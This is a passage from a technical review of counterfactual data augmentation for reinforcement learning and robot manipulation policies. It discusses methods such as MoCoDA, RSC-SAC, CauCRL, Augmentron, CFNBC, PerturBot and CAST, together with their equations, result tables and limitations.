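where m is the number of regions with different masks. Take two objects with 100 positions each, four actions and one region. The first expression is 400 million and the second is 80,000, before both are multiplied by the same logarithm and accuracy terms. Pitis and colleagues note that m may itself grow exponentially with the number of objects, which uses up part of the saving. The calculation also assumes that the data cover all parent configurations evenly, which a demonstrator with a fixed routine would not do.

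Pitis and colleagues argue against building the same structure into the policy instead of generating data. They give the example of a pool table, where several balls may be too far apart to affect one another on the next step, so a model can predict each one separately. But the best shot depends on later collisions, and therefore on where all the balls are. So a policy has to learn from examples of the new combinations even if the dynamics model does not.

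### A diagonal path and two boxes

In the first test, a point moves around a square. A horizontal step changes only the horizontal coordinate and a vertical step only the vertical one, except in the top right quarter, where each step changes both. The recordings contain 20,000 left-to-right and 20,000 bottom-to-top transitions, which together form a route from the bottom left to the top right with a corner in it. The recordings do not cover the shortest route, which is the diagonal.

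On recorded states and actions, a network without the mask predicted best, with a squared error of 0.0014 compared with 0.0023 for the network that used it. On the states and actions that MoCoDA generated, the error was 0.0095 without the mask and 0.0033 with it. Choosing a model by its error on the recorded data would therefore have meant choosing the one that was less accurate on the generated data.

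Policies trained with the generated data learned to take the diagonal. With TD3-BC, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the actions in its data, the average number of steps fell from 40.0 to 21.0. CoDA's swaps reduced it to 21.4, and even randomly drawn states and actions reduced it to 26.1. Much of the gain came from adding data in the middle of the square, regardless of the method used to generate it.

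The second test used the hook and the two boxes. In a simulator, an expert generated a million transitions, always sweeping exactly one box to one side of the table. The policy then had to bring both boxes to the same side. Pitis and colleagues wrote the mask by hand, treating the boxes as independent when more than 5 cm apart. The results table shows success rates over three training runs for TD3-BC and BCQ, another offline algorithm.

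| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0% ± 1.6 | 0.7% ± 0.9 |
| With MoCoDA | 20.7% ± 4.1 | 38.7% ± 7.5 |
| With MoCoDA, box positions evened out | 64.7% ± 4.1 | 84.0% ± 2.8 |
| With MoCoDA, no mask in the model | 14.0% ± 3.3 | 29.3% ± 3.8 |
| Evened out, no mask in the model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 26.0% ± 1.6 |

Evening out the positions matters because combinations of unusual positions are much rarer than each unusual position alone. If each of three independent objects is in an unusual place in 10% of recordings, all three are in unusual places in only 0.1% of generated states. The program therefore discarded many common arrangements, which required knowing that the task depended on the positions of the two boxes. Without the mask, evening out the positions did not help, presumably because the model predicted poorly for rare arrangements.

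Some generated states were impossible because the two boxes overlapped, but the policies still did well. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms failed with every dataset, so the generated data alone were not enough.

The policies trained only on recordings probably failed because the recordings contained no example of the goal, a problem of missing support. Their failure does not show that they relied on a misleading feature.

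### A hidden cause of daylight and traffic

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hidden cause that makes parts of the state correlate. A self-driving car usually sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. Both follow the daily cycle of sun and human activity, which the car does not observe. A policy may learn to drive as if darkness meant an empty road, and fail when a big event brings heavy traffic at night.

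The car in this example learns by driving, not from recordings. It chooses its own actions, so the policy doesn't inherit a demonstrator's habits, but steering and braking can't add traffic to the roads at night. Brightness and traffic therefore remain correlated in the data the car collects.

Ding and colleagues describe such problems with a state-confounded decision process. At each step, a hidden value c comes from a distribution P_c, and each feature i of the next state follows

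next feature i ~ P_i(state, action, c).

The reward depends only on the state and the action. In the robust version, P_c may differ between training and use by a total variation distance of up to σ. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The goal is to find the policy with the highest total reward under the worst permitted P_c.

Ordinary robust reinforcement learning also prepares for a worst case, but it lets the transition probabilities for each state and action shift by up to σ, regardless of what could cause the shift. A small σ allows only a little noise, which doesn't include a busy night. Making σ large enough to include busy nights also allows many situations that could never arise, so the policy becomes too cautious. Varying the hidden cause limits the worst case to changes that different human activity could produce.

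In Theorem 2, Ding and colleagues compare a policy prepared for a shift in the hidden cause with an ordinary robust policy, over T steps with rewards of at most 1 per step. If the permitted shift exceeds one half, there are problems in which the first policy's worst-case total reward is at least T/8 higher. This holds whatever σ the ordinary method uses.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a car chooses route A or B on the first step and cannot switch later. If c = 0, only route A is clear and earns a reward of 1 on each later step. If c = 1, only route B does. During training, c is always 0. The ordinary robust policy takes A, because shifting the transition probabilities lowers the value of A in the worst case without raising the value of B. The policy prepared for changes in c chooses either route with equal probability, so it earns half of the later rewards on average, whatever c is. If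 c becomes 1 with probability 3/4, the ordinary policy earns a quarter of them on average. Over T steps, the difference in expected reward is (T − 1)/4, which is at least T/8 when T is 2 or more.

Raising the probability that c is 1 from 0 to 0.75 is a shift of 0.75, so the printed proof applies only when the permitted shift is at least 0.75. With a permitted shift of 0.6 over 100 steps, the gap in this problem would be 99 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 9.9, which is less than 100/8 = 12.5. The coin toss also gives up half of the later rewards while the training conditions last.

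### One feature from another moment

To train policies, Ding and colleagues use RSC-SAC, which adds altered transitions to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. As the agent gathers experience, the program draws batches of its transitions and alters a fixed share of each batch, with good results for shares between 20% and 70%. For each transition it alters, the program takes these steps:

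1. Pick one feature i of the state s at random.
2. Find the state s_k in the batch with the highest ratio (s_i − s_k,i)² / Σ_{j≠i} (s_j − s_k,j)².
3. Replace the value of feature i in s with the value from s_k.
4. Keep the recorded action, and predict the next state and the reward.

The ratio is high for a state that differs greatly in the chosen feature and little in the others. Suppose the program is changing the brightness of a night-time state with brightness 0.1, traffic 0.2 and speed 0.5, and compares two daytime states with the same speed. A typical day with brightness 0.9 and traffic 0.8 has a ratio of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. A quiet day with brightness 0.8 and traffic 0.3 has a ratio of 0.49/0.01, or 49. The program picks the quiet day and produces a bright scene with light traffic.

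The choice depends on units, because expressing speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies its squared differences by about 13. Replacing a single number can also break a real connection between features. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes lowers performance.

CoDA would have copied the feature's next value along with its present one. RSC-SAC instead predicts the whole next state and the reward with a neural network that learns a mask over its inputs and uses only those the mask allows. Training minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty that grows with the number of ones in the mask, so the network tends to drop inputs it doesn't need. Without the penalty, it might use brightness to predict traffic, and the generated data would contain the old correlation again. However, if brightness and present traffic predicted future traffic equally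 well, the penalty would not favour the correct input, present traffic.

The algorithm is much simpler than the theory. It does not estimate the hidden cause or its distribution, and it has no σ. SAC trains the policy for a high average reward on the mixture of real and altered transitions, rather than for the worst case. The T/8 theorem therefore does not apply to RSC-SAC's policies, and only experiments can show how robust they are.

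### Eight driving and manipulation tasks

Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks, each with a correlation that holds in training but not in the test. Rewards in the table are scaled so that 1 is what SAC earned in unchanged conditions. The three robust methods are ATLA, which trains the policy against an adversary that distorts its observations, and two methods that add random noise to the state. The fourth column gives the best result among these three for each task.

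| Task | Regularity in training | SAC, shifted | Best robust method, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
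| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | Slant of the dirt matches the cube's side | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Door | Low handle on near doors, high on far ones | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC had the highest reward under shift in every task, and in five of them it did about as well as SAC did without shift. Without shift, RSC-SAC's reward was at most 8% lower than SAC's, although it learned more slowly. MoCoDA, which Ding and colleagues ran with an approximate causal graph, scored at most 0.50 under shift.

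Ordinary robust methods helped little against these shifts and sometimes did worse than SAC, as all three did in the CarType and Crossing tasks. But RSC-SAC had no general advantage against noise. When Ding and colleagues added slight noise to the Lift task, RSC-SAC scored 0.94, close to the 0.96 of a method trained for that noise. With ten times as much noise, it scored 0.44, slightly below SAC's 0.46.

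The largest gain was in the Behavior task, which, unlike most of the others, tests the policy on behaviour missing from the training data. The other car always accelerates in training but brakes to block the policy's car in the test. A task like Stack, by contrast, only rearranges familiar positions. Altering one feature at a time may have taught the policy to respond to the other car's actual position and speed, but Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation.

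An ablation study removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. In the Behavior task, the reward under shift fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the learned mask, to 0.41 without the prediction of a new outcome, and to 0.66 without the component that stands in for the hidden cause. In the Crossing task, the same removals lowered it from 1.04 to 0.87, 0.89 and 0.96. All of these versions still did better than plain SAC, so no single part accounts for the whole gain.

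Another possible explanation was a penalty on the policy's first layer, which pushes the policy to use fewer inputs. Adding that penalty to SAC helped when the misleading feature was irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a cube. It did not help when both correlated features mattered, as in the Stack task, where a policy that ignored the plate would lack the information it needs to place the cube.

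The same researchers designed the tasks and the algorithm. The policies received 12 to 110 numbers describing the scene instead of camera images. The replacement rule cannot be applied directly to camera images, because copying a single pixel from another image would not produce a realistic scene.

### A demonstrator who can see the wind

An agent that collects its own data observes the effects of its actions, but a model learned from demonstrations can get those effects wrong if the demonstrator acted on hidden information, like the shop manager who had heard about the festival. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a short corridor beside lava. An expert who can feel the wind walks on when it is favourable and otherwise waits. The recordings contain almost no accidents, so a learner that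 cannot feel the wind concludes that walking on is safe.

CauCRL modifies contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to reach whatever goal it is given. In the standard version, a network called the critic learns to distinguish states that came later in the same recording from unrelated states. The critic's score indicates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. Here, the later states are misleading because they followed actions that the expert took only when they were safe.

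CauCRL replaces the recorded later states with predicted ones. It keeps both the unrelated states used for comparison and the policy update rule, which favours high-scoring actions while keeping the policy close to the demonstrations.

The predictions come from asking what would have happened if the agent had taken action a when the expert in fact chose a′. If a and a′ are the same, the recordings contain the answer. Otherwise they do not, and Huang and colleagues assume a bad outcome. Suppose the expert walks on in 70% of cases, always safely, and waits in 30%. For an agent that always walks on, the chance of a safe step is

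0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × q,

where q is the unknown chance that walking on would have been safe when the expert waited. Standard training in effect sets q to 1. The worst case sets it to 0, which gives 0.7 for one step and 0.7³, or about 34%, for three. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst case over all answers compatible with the recordings never overstates the agent's discounted chance of reaching the goal. The proof assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step.

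A neural network approximates the worst case. For actions that the expert took, it learns to predict the recorded next state. For other actions, it learns to predict failure states, such as being in the lava, so the designer also needs some recordings of failures. Limiting how sharply the network's output can change keeps its predictions for very similar actions close together.

The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs, with standard errors where they are not zero or were not stated as such.

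| Task | Recorded later states | Predicted later states |
|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 0.513 | 0.919 ± 0.036 |
| Maze with a swamp | 0.347 | 1.00 |
| Walking robot among falling rocks | 0.629 ± 0.015 | 0.815 ± 0.030 |

In the first two tasks, CauCRL's policies always took a longer, safe route, which in the corridor took about 39 steps instead of 13. The swamp maze matches the calculation above, because its short route crosses three cells that are each impassable 30% of the time. Standard training always sent the agent along the short route, and the agent succeeded in about 34% of attempts. These tasks break a correlation from training, because walking on is no longer reliably safe without the expert's knowledge of the hazard.

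The third comparison is harder to interpret. To train the prediction network for the walking robot, Huang and colleagues added crossings in which they overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and recorded the collisions. These interventions directly show the hidden hazard's effect, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. The rocks also stayed active or inactive for a whole episode, which violates the assumption in the proof.

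Some demonstrations in the corridor and the swamp maze followed the safe route, so the policies there only had to choose between known routes, not discover a new one. The pessimism could also make them avoid a good route. If the expert had often stopped in a harmless corridor just to rest, CauCRL would still predict bad outcomes for walking on at those moments and might send the agent on a longer route.

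## How are images edited when the correct action stays the same?

Designers have to edit the pictures themselves when a policy works from camera images, because its input contains no list of object positions that a program could swap between recordings. In the simplest case, they change only things that should not affect the robot's movement, such as the background, lighting or clutter on a worktop, and keep the recorded action as the training label.

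D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, write the image as g(x, η), where x is the state of the task, including the positions of the robot and the objects, and η stands for visual nuisances. The policy also receives q, the robot's own joint readings. Changing η to η′ is safe if the expert's action a* stays the same:

a*(g(x, η), q) = a*(g(x, η′), q).

Replacing a mug with a wide salad bowl changes the correct action, because the gripper would have to take the bowl by its rim, while the recorded movement closes the fingers around a mug. Adding a cereal box between the gripper and the mug also changes it, because the arm would have to go around the box. Recolouring the mug doesn't change the correct action, but if the instruction names the mug's colour, the program has to rewrite the instruction too.

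### From random textures to generated scenes

Such edits are easy in a simulator. Domain randomisation, used since at least 2017, renders the same movement again with random textures and lighting. Real recordings can't be re-rendered this way, so in 2023 ROSIE and GenAug used text-to-image models to paint new objects, distractors and backgrounds into robot images. Kim, Choi and colleagues point out in *ReShoot* (2026) that these methods edit single frames, so a change does not carry over to the rest of the recording or to a second camera. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) also edits distractors directly into real images. In a comparison in *RoboAug* (2026), success with GenAug fell from 80% to 55% as the number of distractors rose to ten, while RoboAug still succeeded in 90% of trials.

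Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, generate one new scene per recording and reuse it for all frames and cameras:

1. Find the pixels to keep. The joint readings give the position of every part of the robot, and projecting a 3D model of the robot into each camera gives its outline. A language model turns the task description into search terms for the relevant objects, and a segmentation model finds their outlines.
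2. Recover the empty scene. For each pixel, the program takes the median over frames in which neither the robot nor a task object covers it.
3. Generate a new scene from this picture and a text prompt. The result is a top-down image of the work surface and six images of the surroundings, one for each face of an imaginary cube.
4. Render the new surface or surroundings from each camera's position, including the moving camera on the robot's wrist, and paste the original robot and object pixels on top.

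Augmentron saves time by running its image generator once per scene instead of once per frame. It processed half an hour of recordings from four cameras in 0.47 hours, while RoboEngine, which generates backgrounds frame by frame, took 8.14 hours.

ReShoot edits recordings without needing outlines of individual objects. A vision-language model describes the recording and changes one attribute in its description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator then redraws the whole recording from the new description and the edges in the original frames. The edges hold the robot and the objects roughly in place, so ReShoot can keep the recorded actions. But the generator receives only the edges from the original frames, so other colours and textures change along with the bowl's. The wrist camera's edge maps before and after redrawing had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.96 for consecutive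 real frames, so redrawing preserves the geometry only approximately.

### Do the cameras have to agree?

Editing each camera's images separately is simpler, but the policy may then see the same cup as red from above and blue from the wrist. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this mismatch hurts the policy in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* They replayed recordings of seven LIBERO tasks in the simulator and gave each camera the same mix of edits in every condition. In one condition both cameras showed the same edit, and in the other each camera was edited independently.

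Mismatched textures and lighting changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average. Independent target colours did no measurable harm either, and a phantom object that appeared in only one camera reduced success no more than one that appeared in both or neither. The intervals rule out average drops of more than about 2.6 points, though drops on single tasks could be larger.

Conflicting positions did reduce success. In a further test, both cameras always showed the target 10 cm from its true place. Success was 3.3 points lower (90% credible interval 0.6 to 6.3) when the two displacements were at right angles than when they were in the same direction. Colours that conflict between cameras may therefore be acceptable in edited images, but conflicting positions probably are not. Jiang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and the result may not carry over to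 large pretrained policies or real robots.

In their data, the benefit of editing also varied widely by task. With consistent edits to textures and lighting, success on unfamiliar appearances rose 10 points on average, but it rose 48 points for putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket and fell 11 points for opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside.

### New clutter, surfaces and colours

Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained vision-language-action model, on 1,793 real demonstrations of three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. To train a second policy on the same amount of data, they replaced half of the demonstrations with edited ones. Each number in the table comes from 150 trials on a real robot, 50 per task.

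| Test condition | Recordings only | Half replaced by edits | Augmentron, 3× data | RoboEngine, 2× data | Masked noise, 2× data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 66.7% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 57.3% | 68.7% |
| Added distractors | 18.0% | 45.3% | 66.0% | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Steel work surface | 50.7% | 67.3% | 60.7% | 41.3% | 48.0% |

The first two columns are the controlled comparison. Success with distractors more than doubled, but success on the cup task in the original setup fell from 86% to 72%. The other three policies trained for longer and on more data, so their figures are not directly comparable with the first two.

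Masked noise, in the last column, did surprisingly well. It corrupts the pixels outside the robot and the task objects without making them look like a real place. Under both shifts it did about as well as RoboEngine's generated backgrounds, given the margin of error with 150 trials. Augmentron did better than either, but it had more data, and Tandon and colleagues did not test its components separately. They also trained only one policy per task and recipe, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation in training.

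Kim, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model, on LIBERO. Under familiar conditions, a policy that took half of its training examples from redrawn recordings succeeded in 96.5% of 2,000 trials, compared with 96.9% for a policy trained only on the originals. On 2,395 trials from LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes, the mixed policy succeeded in 85.5% and the originals-only policy in 82.3%. A policy trained only on redrawn recordings did much worse, succeeding in 77.0% of trials under familiar conditions and 64.3% on LIBERO-Plus.

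The largest gain, 22.5 points, was for changed camera angles, which ReShoot never edits. There was no gain for lighting, even though the descriptions often changed it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general visual variety rather than from breaking a particular correlation.

Both studies test unfamiliar appearances without first pairing a misleading feature with the right action. Kim, Choi and colleagues come closer to the problem of spurious features with a test on two real robots, in which they changed the colour of the objects to be grasped. Policies trained only on the original recordings never succeeded with the recoloured objects, while adding redrawn recordings raised success to 42.9% on one robot and 47.5% on the other. A policy that finds the target by its recorded colour would also fail this test, but these policies may instead handle new colours poorly in general.

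### Choosing edits by their effect on the policy

D'urso and colleagues look for edits that the policy can't yet handle, since random ones waste effort on changes it already handles. Their method, Counterfactual Nuisance Behaviour Cloning (CFNBC), runs a trained policy on pairs of images of the same moment, one clean and one altered. The correct action is the same for both, so if the policy's outputs differ, at least one is wrong, unless the task allows several good actions.

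The size of this difference is the action drift. For a short stretch of a recording with time steps t, it is

d = average over t of ‖N(action for altered image) − N(action for clean image)‖,

where N puts all dimensions of the action on a common scale. If the clean image gives (0.2, 0.5) and the altered one (0.8, −0.3), the drift is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. Measuring drift requires no trials with the robot. Across the altered conditions, its rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.95 in one task and 0.88 in the other.

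The obvious next step would be to train on the edits with the highest drift, but many of these may expose the same weakness. CFNBC therefore also records how the action changed, using the average, spread and largest size of the change in each dimension. From these it calculates a similarity A(i, j) between every two candidates, and looks for a set R of at most K candidates that maximises

Σ_i w_i · max_{j in R} A(i, j).

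The weight w_i can increase with the drift of candidate i. Suppose a cloth under the cube makes the policy move the arm to the left in eight candidates, each with a drift of 1.0, and a shadow makes it open the gripper early in two, each with a drift of 0.9. Let similarity be 1 within each group and 0 between them. A set of two cloth candidates scores 8, while a set with one candidate from each group scores 8 + 1.8 = 9.8. The program builds the set greedily, adding whichever candidate raises the score most, then fine-tunes the policy on the original demonstrations and the chosen edits with their recorded actions.

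D'urso and colleagues tested this in simulation with ACT, a policy network that predicts short sequences of actions. The two tasks were passing a cube from one arm to another and stacking two cubes with one arm. The researchers varied the colours, lighting, distractors and surface under the cubes across 22 altered conditions. They ran 100 trials of each policy per condition, and the table shows averages over three training runs. The last column shows results for new versions of the same kinds of change, which were not used to choose or make the edits.

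| Task | Added edits | Clean scenes | 22 altered conditions | New alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | None | 96% | 30% | 2% |
| Handover | 20 random | 80% | 56% | 11% |
| Handover | 20 with highest drift | 90% | 74% | 32% |
| Handover | 20 chosen by CFNBC | 97% | 96% | 57% |
| Handover | 500 random | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Stacking | None | 90% | 32% | 4% |
| Stacking | 30 random | 87% | 60% | 42% |
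| Stacking | 30 with highest drift | 92% | 63% | 44% |
| Stacking | 30 chosen by CFNBC | 90% | 76% | 48% |
| Stacking | 500 random | 88% | 89% | 57% |

When only a few edits can be made, choosing them carefully clearly helps. But the edits came from the same 22 conditions as the main test, so the last column is a better guide to performance elsewhere. In that column, the advantage over random edits in stacking shrinks to six points. The policies did best on the new alterations in both tasks with 500 random edits, so if edits are easy to make, there may be little reason to choose among them. The case for CFNBC is stronger when a person has to rebuild the scene and record it again for each edit, an approach D'urso and colleagues suggest but have not tried.

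The experiments show that some edits help more than others. Despite the paper's title, they do not compare edits with additional clean demonstrations, because they include no policy trained on such demonstrations. The edits also add visual variety rather than reversing a correlation that held in training.

### A decoy in front of the wrist camera

*Perturbot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that, as an expert reaches for an object, the object fills more and more of the wrist camera's view. Because of this correlation, a policy can learn to grasp whatever is prominent in that view without using the instruction.

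Their explanation uses mutual information. Let d be the target (the object to grasp), e the instruction, and s the object that dominates the wrist view. Then I(d; e | s) measures how much the instruction reveals about the target once s is known. If there are two equally likely targets and the correct one always dominates the wrist view, this quantity is zero bits, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind leaves it at zero. If the other object dominated the view half of the time, it would be one bit, and the policy would have to use the instruction to choose correctly.

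PerturBot uses an image generator to add a distractor to the wrist-camera image. It keeps the edit only if the target, the grasp path and any signs of contact remain visible, and the distractor doesn't appear to create a new collision. The head-camera image and the instruction stay the same, and the policy still learns to predict the recorded action with the model's usual loss.

The full method also adds detailed descriptions of the objects and movements, and recordings of random and failed movements labelled with what the arm actually did. These additions address other shortcuts, such as lifting the gripper after it has closed on nothing.

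Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations in which a two-armed robot puts a named object into a named container. They tested each policy on the same 50 new layouts of six objects and three containers. In 50 separate trials, they placed a real distractor near the wrist camera, but off the path of the grasp, to test whether the policy would move toward it. These trials break a known training correlation because the prominent object is no longer the right one. Because the distractor is real, a policy also can't pass by recognising traces of digital editing.

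They also devised an offline score, GroundFscore, that covers a gap in action drift. A policy that ignores its cameras has no drift at all, but is useless. The score therefore combines R, the policy's response to edits that should change nothing, with S, the share of the required change that it makes when an edit should change the action, for example because the target has moved:

score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

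A policy that never responds has R = 0 and S = 0, and scores zero. The table gives the score for visual edits.

| Training data | Success on 50 layouts | Drawn to distractor | Visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 0.29 |
| Noise and dropout | 44% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Decoys placed anywhere | 40% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Decoys off the grasp path | 52% | 36% | 0.51 |
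| Descriptions and extra movements, no decoys | 68% | 58% | 0.31 |
| Full PerturBot | 84% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 0.16 |

The decoys nearly halved how often the policy was drawn to the distractor, while doubling the demonstrations hardly changed it. The decoys' effect on ordinary success is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the success rates of 42% and 52% each extend about 14 points either side. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs.

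Where the decoys are placed also matters. When they could appear anywhere, including in the gripper's path, the success rate was no higher than without them. Some of those edits changed the correct action, but the training label stayed the same.

The policy without a wrist camera was distracted least often but performed worst. In a test of picking the instructed object, it succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 90% for PerturBot and 88% for the policy trained on demonstrations alone. PerturBot's resistance to distractors therefore did not come from ignoring the wrist camera's view.

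The decoys appear in only one of the two cameras, so a policy could in principle use the mismatch to recognise them. The trials with real distractors suggest that this did little harm, which is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding about phantom objects.

A second experiment used 50 simulated tasks from RoboTwin 2.0. The policies trained on clean scenes and were tested with random textures, lighting, clutter, table heights and instruction wording. PerturBot succeeded in 58.2% of these trials and in 73.4% of trials in clean scenes. Without the decoys, it succeeded in 49.8% and 72.6%, and the published results for π0.5 are 46.0% and 70.7%. The test varied many features at once, so it does not isolate the effect of any one correlation.

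### Swapping the object in the gripper

Changing the grasped object is riskier than changing the background, because the recorded movement has to fit the new object. *Pose6DAug* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the swap in three dimensions. A program reconstructs the new object's shape from a picture, erases the old object from the recording and fills in the background. It then renders the new object in every camera view at the old one's position and orientation, with the original gripper in front of it where the gripper should block the view.

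Once the gripper has closed, the object has to move with it. If G(t) and O(t) describe the position and orientation of the gripper and the object, and the gripper closes at time c, then

O(t) = G(t) · G(c)⁻¹ · O(c).

After the fingers close, the object stays in the same place relative to the gripper. All cameras show the same 3D object in the same place, so their images are automatically consistent.

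The recorded grasp must also work on the new object. Lee and colleagues therefore swap objects only within a category, such as one bottle for another, and adjust the height of a replacement that would be too short for the gripper to reach. For variety, they also rotate the object and shift it slightly along the gripper's line of approach. In their checks, the grasp stayed plausible over a wide range of rotations. Shifting the object beyond the 10 mm range seen in the demonstrations made the grasp implausible in 24 of 56 cases, and shrinking it to 80–90% of its fitted size did so in all eight cases. If the new object needs a grasp from another side, these adjustments cannot make the recorded action correct.

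The experiments used GR00T-1.5, another vision-language-action model. A simulated robot moved objects from a kitchen counter to a cabinet, and a real arm put objects in a basket. The comparison method, VACE, edits each camera's video separately.

| Test | Original policy | VACE | Pose6DAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar categories | 52.2% | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| Simulation, unseen categories | 36.9% | 40.4% | 42.9% |
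| Simulation, eight difficult objects (160 trials) | 9.4% | 15.0% | 21.2% |
| Real robot, four new objects (120 trials) | 10.0% | 8.3% | 25.0% |

The first two rows come from sets of 200 trials. Judging by the averages, only about a third of those trials involved unseen categories, so a gain of six points there could be chance. The gains on the difficult objects and the real robot are clearer, though the policy still failed in at least three quarters of the trials. The paper's headline improvement of 16.5% is relative and matches a rise from VACE's 21.2% to 24.7% on unseen categories, in episodes chosen because the original policy had failed with those objects.

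New shapes explain only part of the improvement. On the eight difficult objects, swapping alone raised success from 9.4% to 13.8%, while rotating, shifting and rescaling the original objects instead raised it to 15.6%. Lee and colleagues also made the edits for the same objects they used in these tests, so the policy had seen those objects in edited demonstrations, though it had never handled them in a recorded one. The results therefore show that edits can prepare a policy for objects the designer has chosen in advance, but they do not test whether the original policy had relied on a particular spurious feature.

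## How are counterfactuals labelled when the correct action changes?

A policy must respond to relevant changes as well as ignore irrelevant ones. If someone swaps the red and blue kettles, the arm should go to the other burner, and if a child steps into the road, the car should brake. The original recordings don't contain these actions, so a program that edits the scene must also find a new training label.

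Only edits that change the correct action can teach a policy when to act differently. They also reduce the policy's reliance on spurious features more directly than edits that preserve the action. If the same picture of a kitchen appears with two requests that call for different movements, the picture alone no longer predicts the movement.

### Where a new action can come from

In the kettle example, the correct movement may already be in the data, because other recordings show the arm fetching the blue kettle from the front burner. Usually, though, no recording fits, and the designer needs another source for the correct action.

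Labelling counterfactuals with a second policy takes the fewest resources. OILCA uses a clone of the expert, so the labels contain the clone's mistakes, including any spurious correlation it has learned. The risk is smaller if the second policy has a narrow task, such as turning left on command without hitting anything.

A planner calculates a path from a map, traffic rules and the positions of objects. Its path is right only if those inputs include everything that matters. For example, a planner with no information about ice will recommend the same braking distance on an icy road as on a dry one.

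With a simulator and a reward, a program can try many actions and use the highest-scoring one as the label. The simulated images may differ from real ones, and the reward may omit something. For example, if the reward penalises collisions but gives no credit for progress, the highest-scoring action is to stand still.

A language model can often identify a sensible action, such as turning left toward the door. It is less reliable at specifying how many centimetres to move, because it has to estimate distances from a picture.

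People can demonstrate the new action, but each demonstration takes time, and somebody has to set up the altered scene first. Labelling edited images is quicker, but a person labelling driving images has to choose a steering angle without feeling how the car responds.

### Robots that carry out the familiar task

The correct action most clearly changes when the instruction changes. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often robot policies act on the scene and ignore the instruction. Its test, LIBERO-CF, uses scene layouts from the LIBERO suite with 50 new tasks, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background during training. It records how often the robot completes the requested task and how often it completes the one it was trained to do in that scene.

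| Policy | Practised tasks | Practised tasks, instruction removed | New tasks | Did the practised task when asked for a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Low success on the new tasks could mean that the robots lacked the skill, since the LIBERO training data included few or no demonstrations of them. The last column is better evidence of ignored instructions, because the robots competently did something nobody had asked for. Fang and colleagues also removed the practised object from one group of scenes and repeated the same new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, so the object had been drawing the policies away from tasks they could do. The failures in the other 60% of attempts must have other causes.

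In one part of LIBERO, several tasks share the same scene, so only the instruction specifies which task to do. The three policies succeeded there in 96–98% of trials with the instruction and in about 10% or less without it. The same networks therefore learn to use language if the training data make it necessary.

### CAST: several instructions for one scene

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, create this situation artificially, by adding instructions that a robot could have followed at a recorded moment but didn't. For a wheeled robot that navigates by camera, the method has six steps:

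1. Split each recording into short segments and label each one "turn left", "turn right", "adjust left", "adjust right", "go forward" or "stop". A simple rule does this from changes in the robot's heading and the distance it covers.
2. Have a vision-language model write instructions that describe the whole recording, then discard those that conflict with the segment labels. This step is necessary because the navigation recordings came without instructions.
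3. Train a small policy on the segments to carry out the six commands.
4. At the boundaries between segments, ask the vision-language model for another instruction that would have been possible there, along with the matching command.
5. Have the small policy generate the next eight steps for that command, given the camera image at the boundary.
6. Train the final policy on the recorded and generated endings.

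For example, suppose the robot turned right into a hallway, and there was a door on its left. The language model might propose the instruction "go to the door" with the command "turn left", and the small policy would generate a left turn that avoids the wall. The language model chooses what to do and the small policy works out how to do it, so neither has to do both. The part of the recording before the turn keeps its actions and is now paired with both the original instruction and the new one.

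The program generates no new camera images. It does not need them because the final policy predicts several steps at once from a single image, and the image at the boundary is real. But the data do not include what the robot would have seen after turning left, or what it should do next.

### Why the extra endings make the instruction useful

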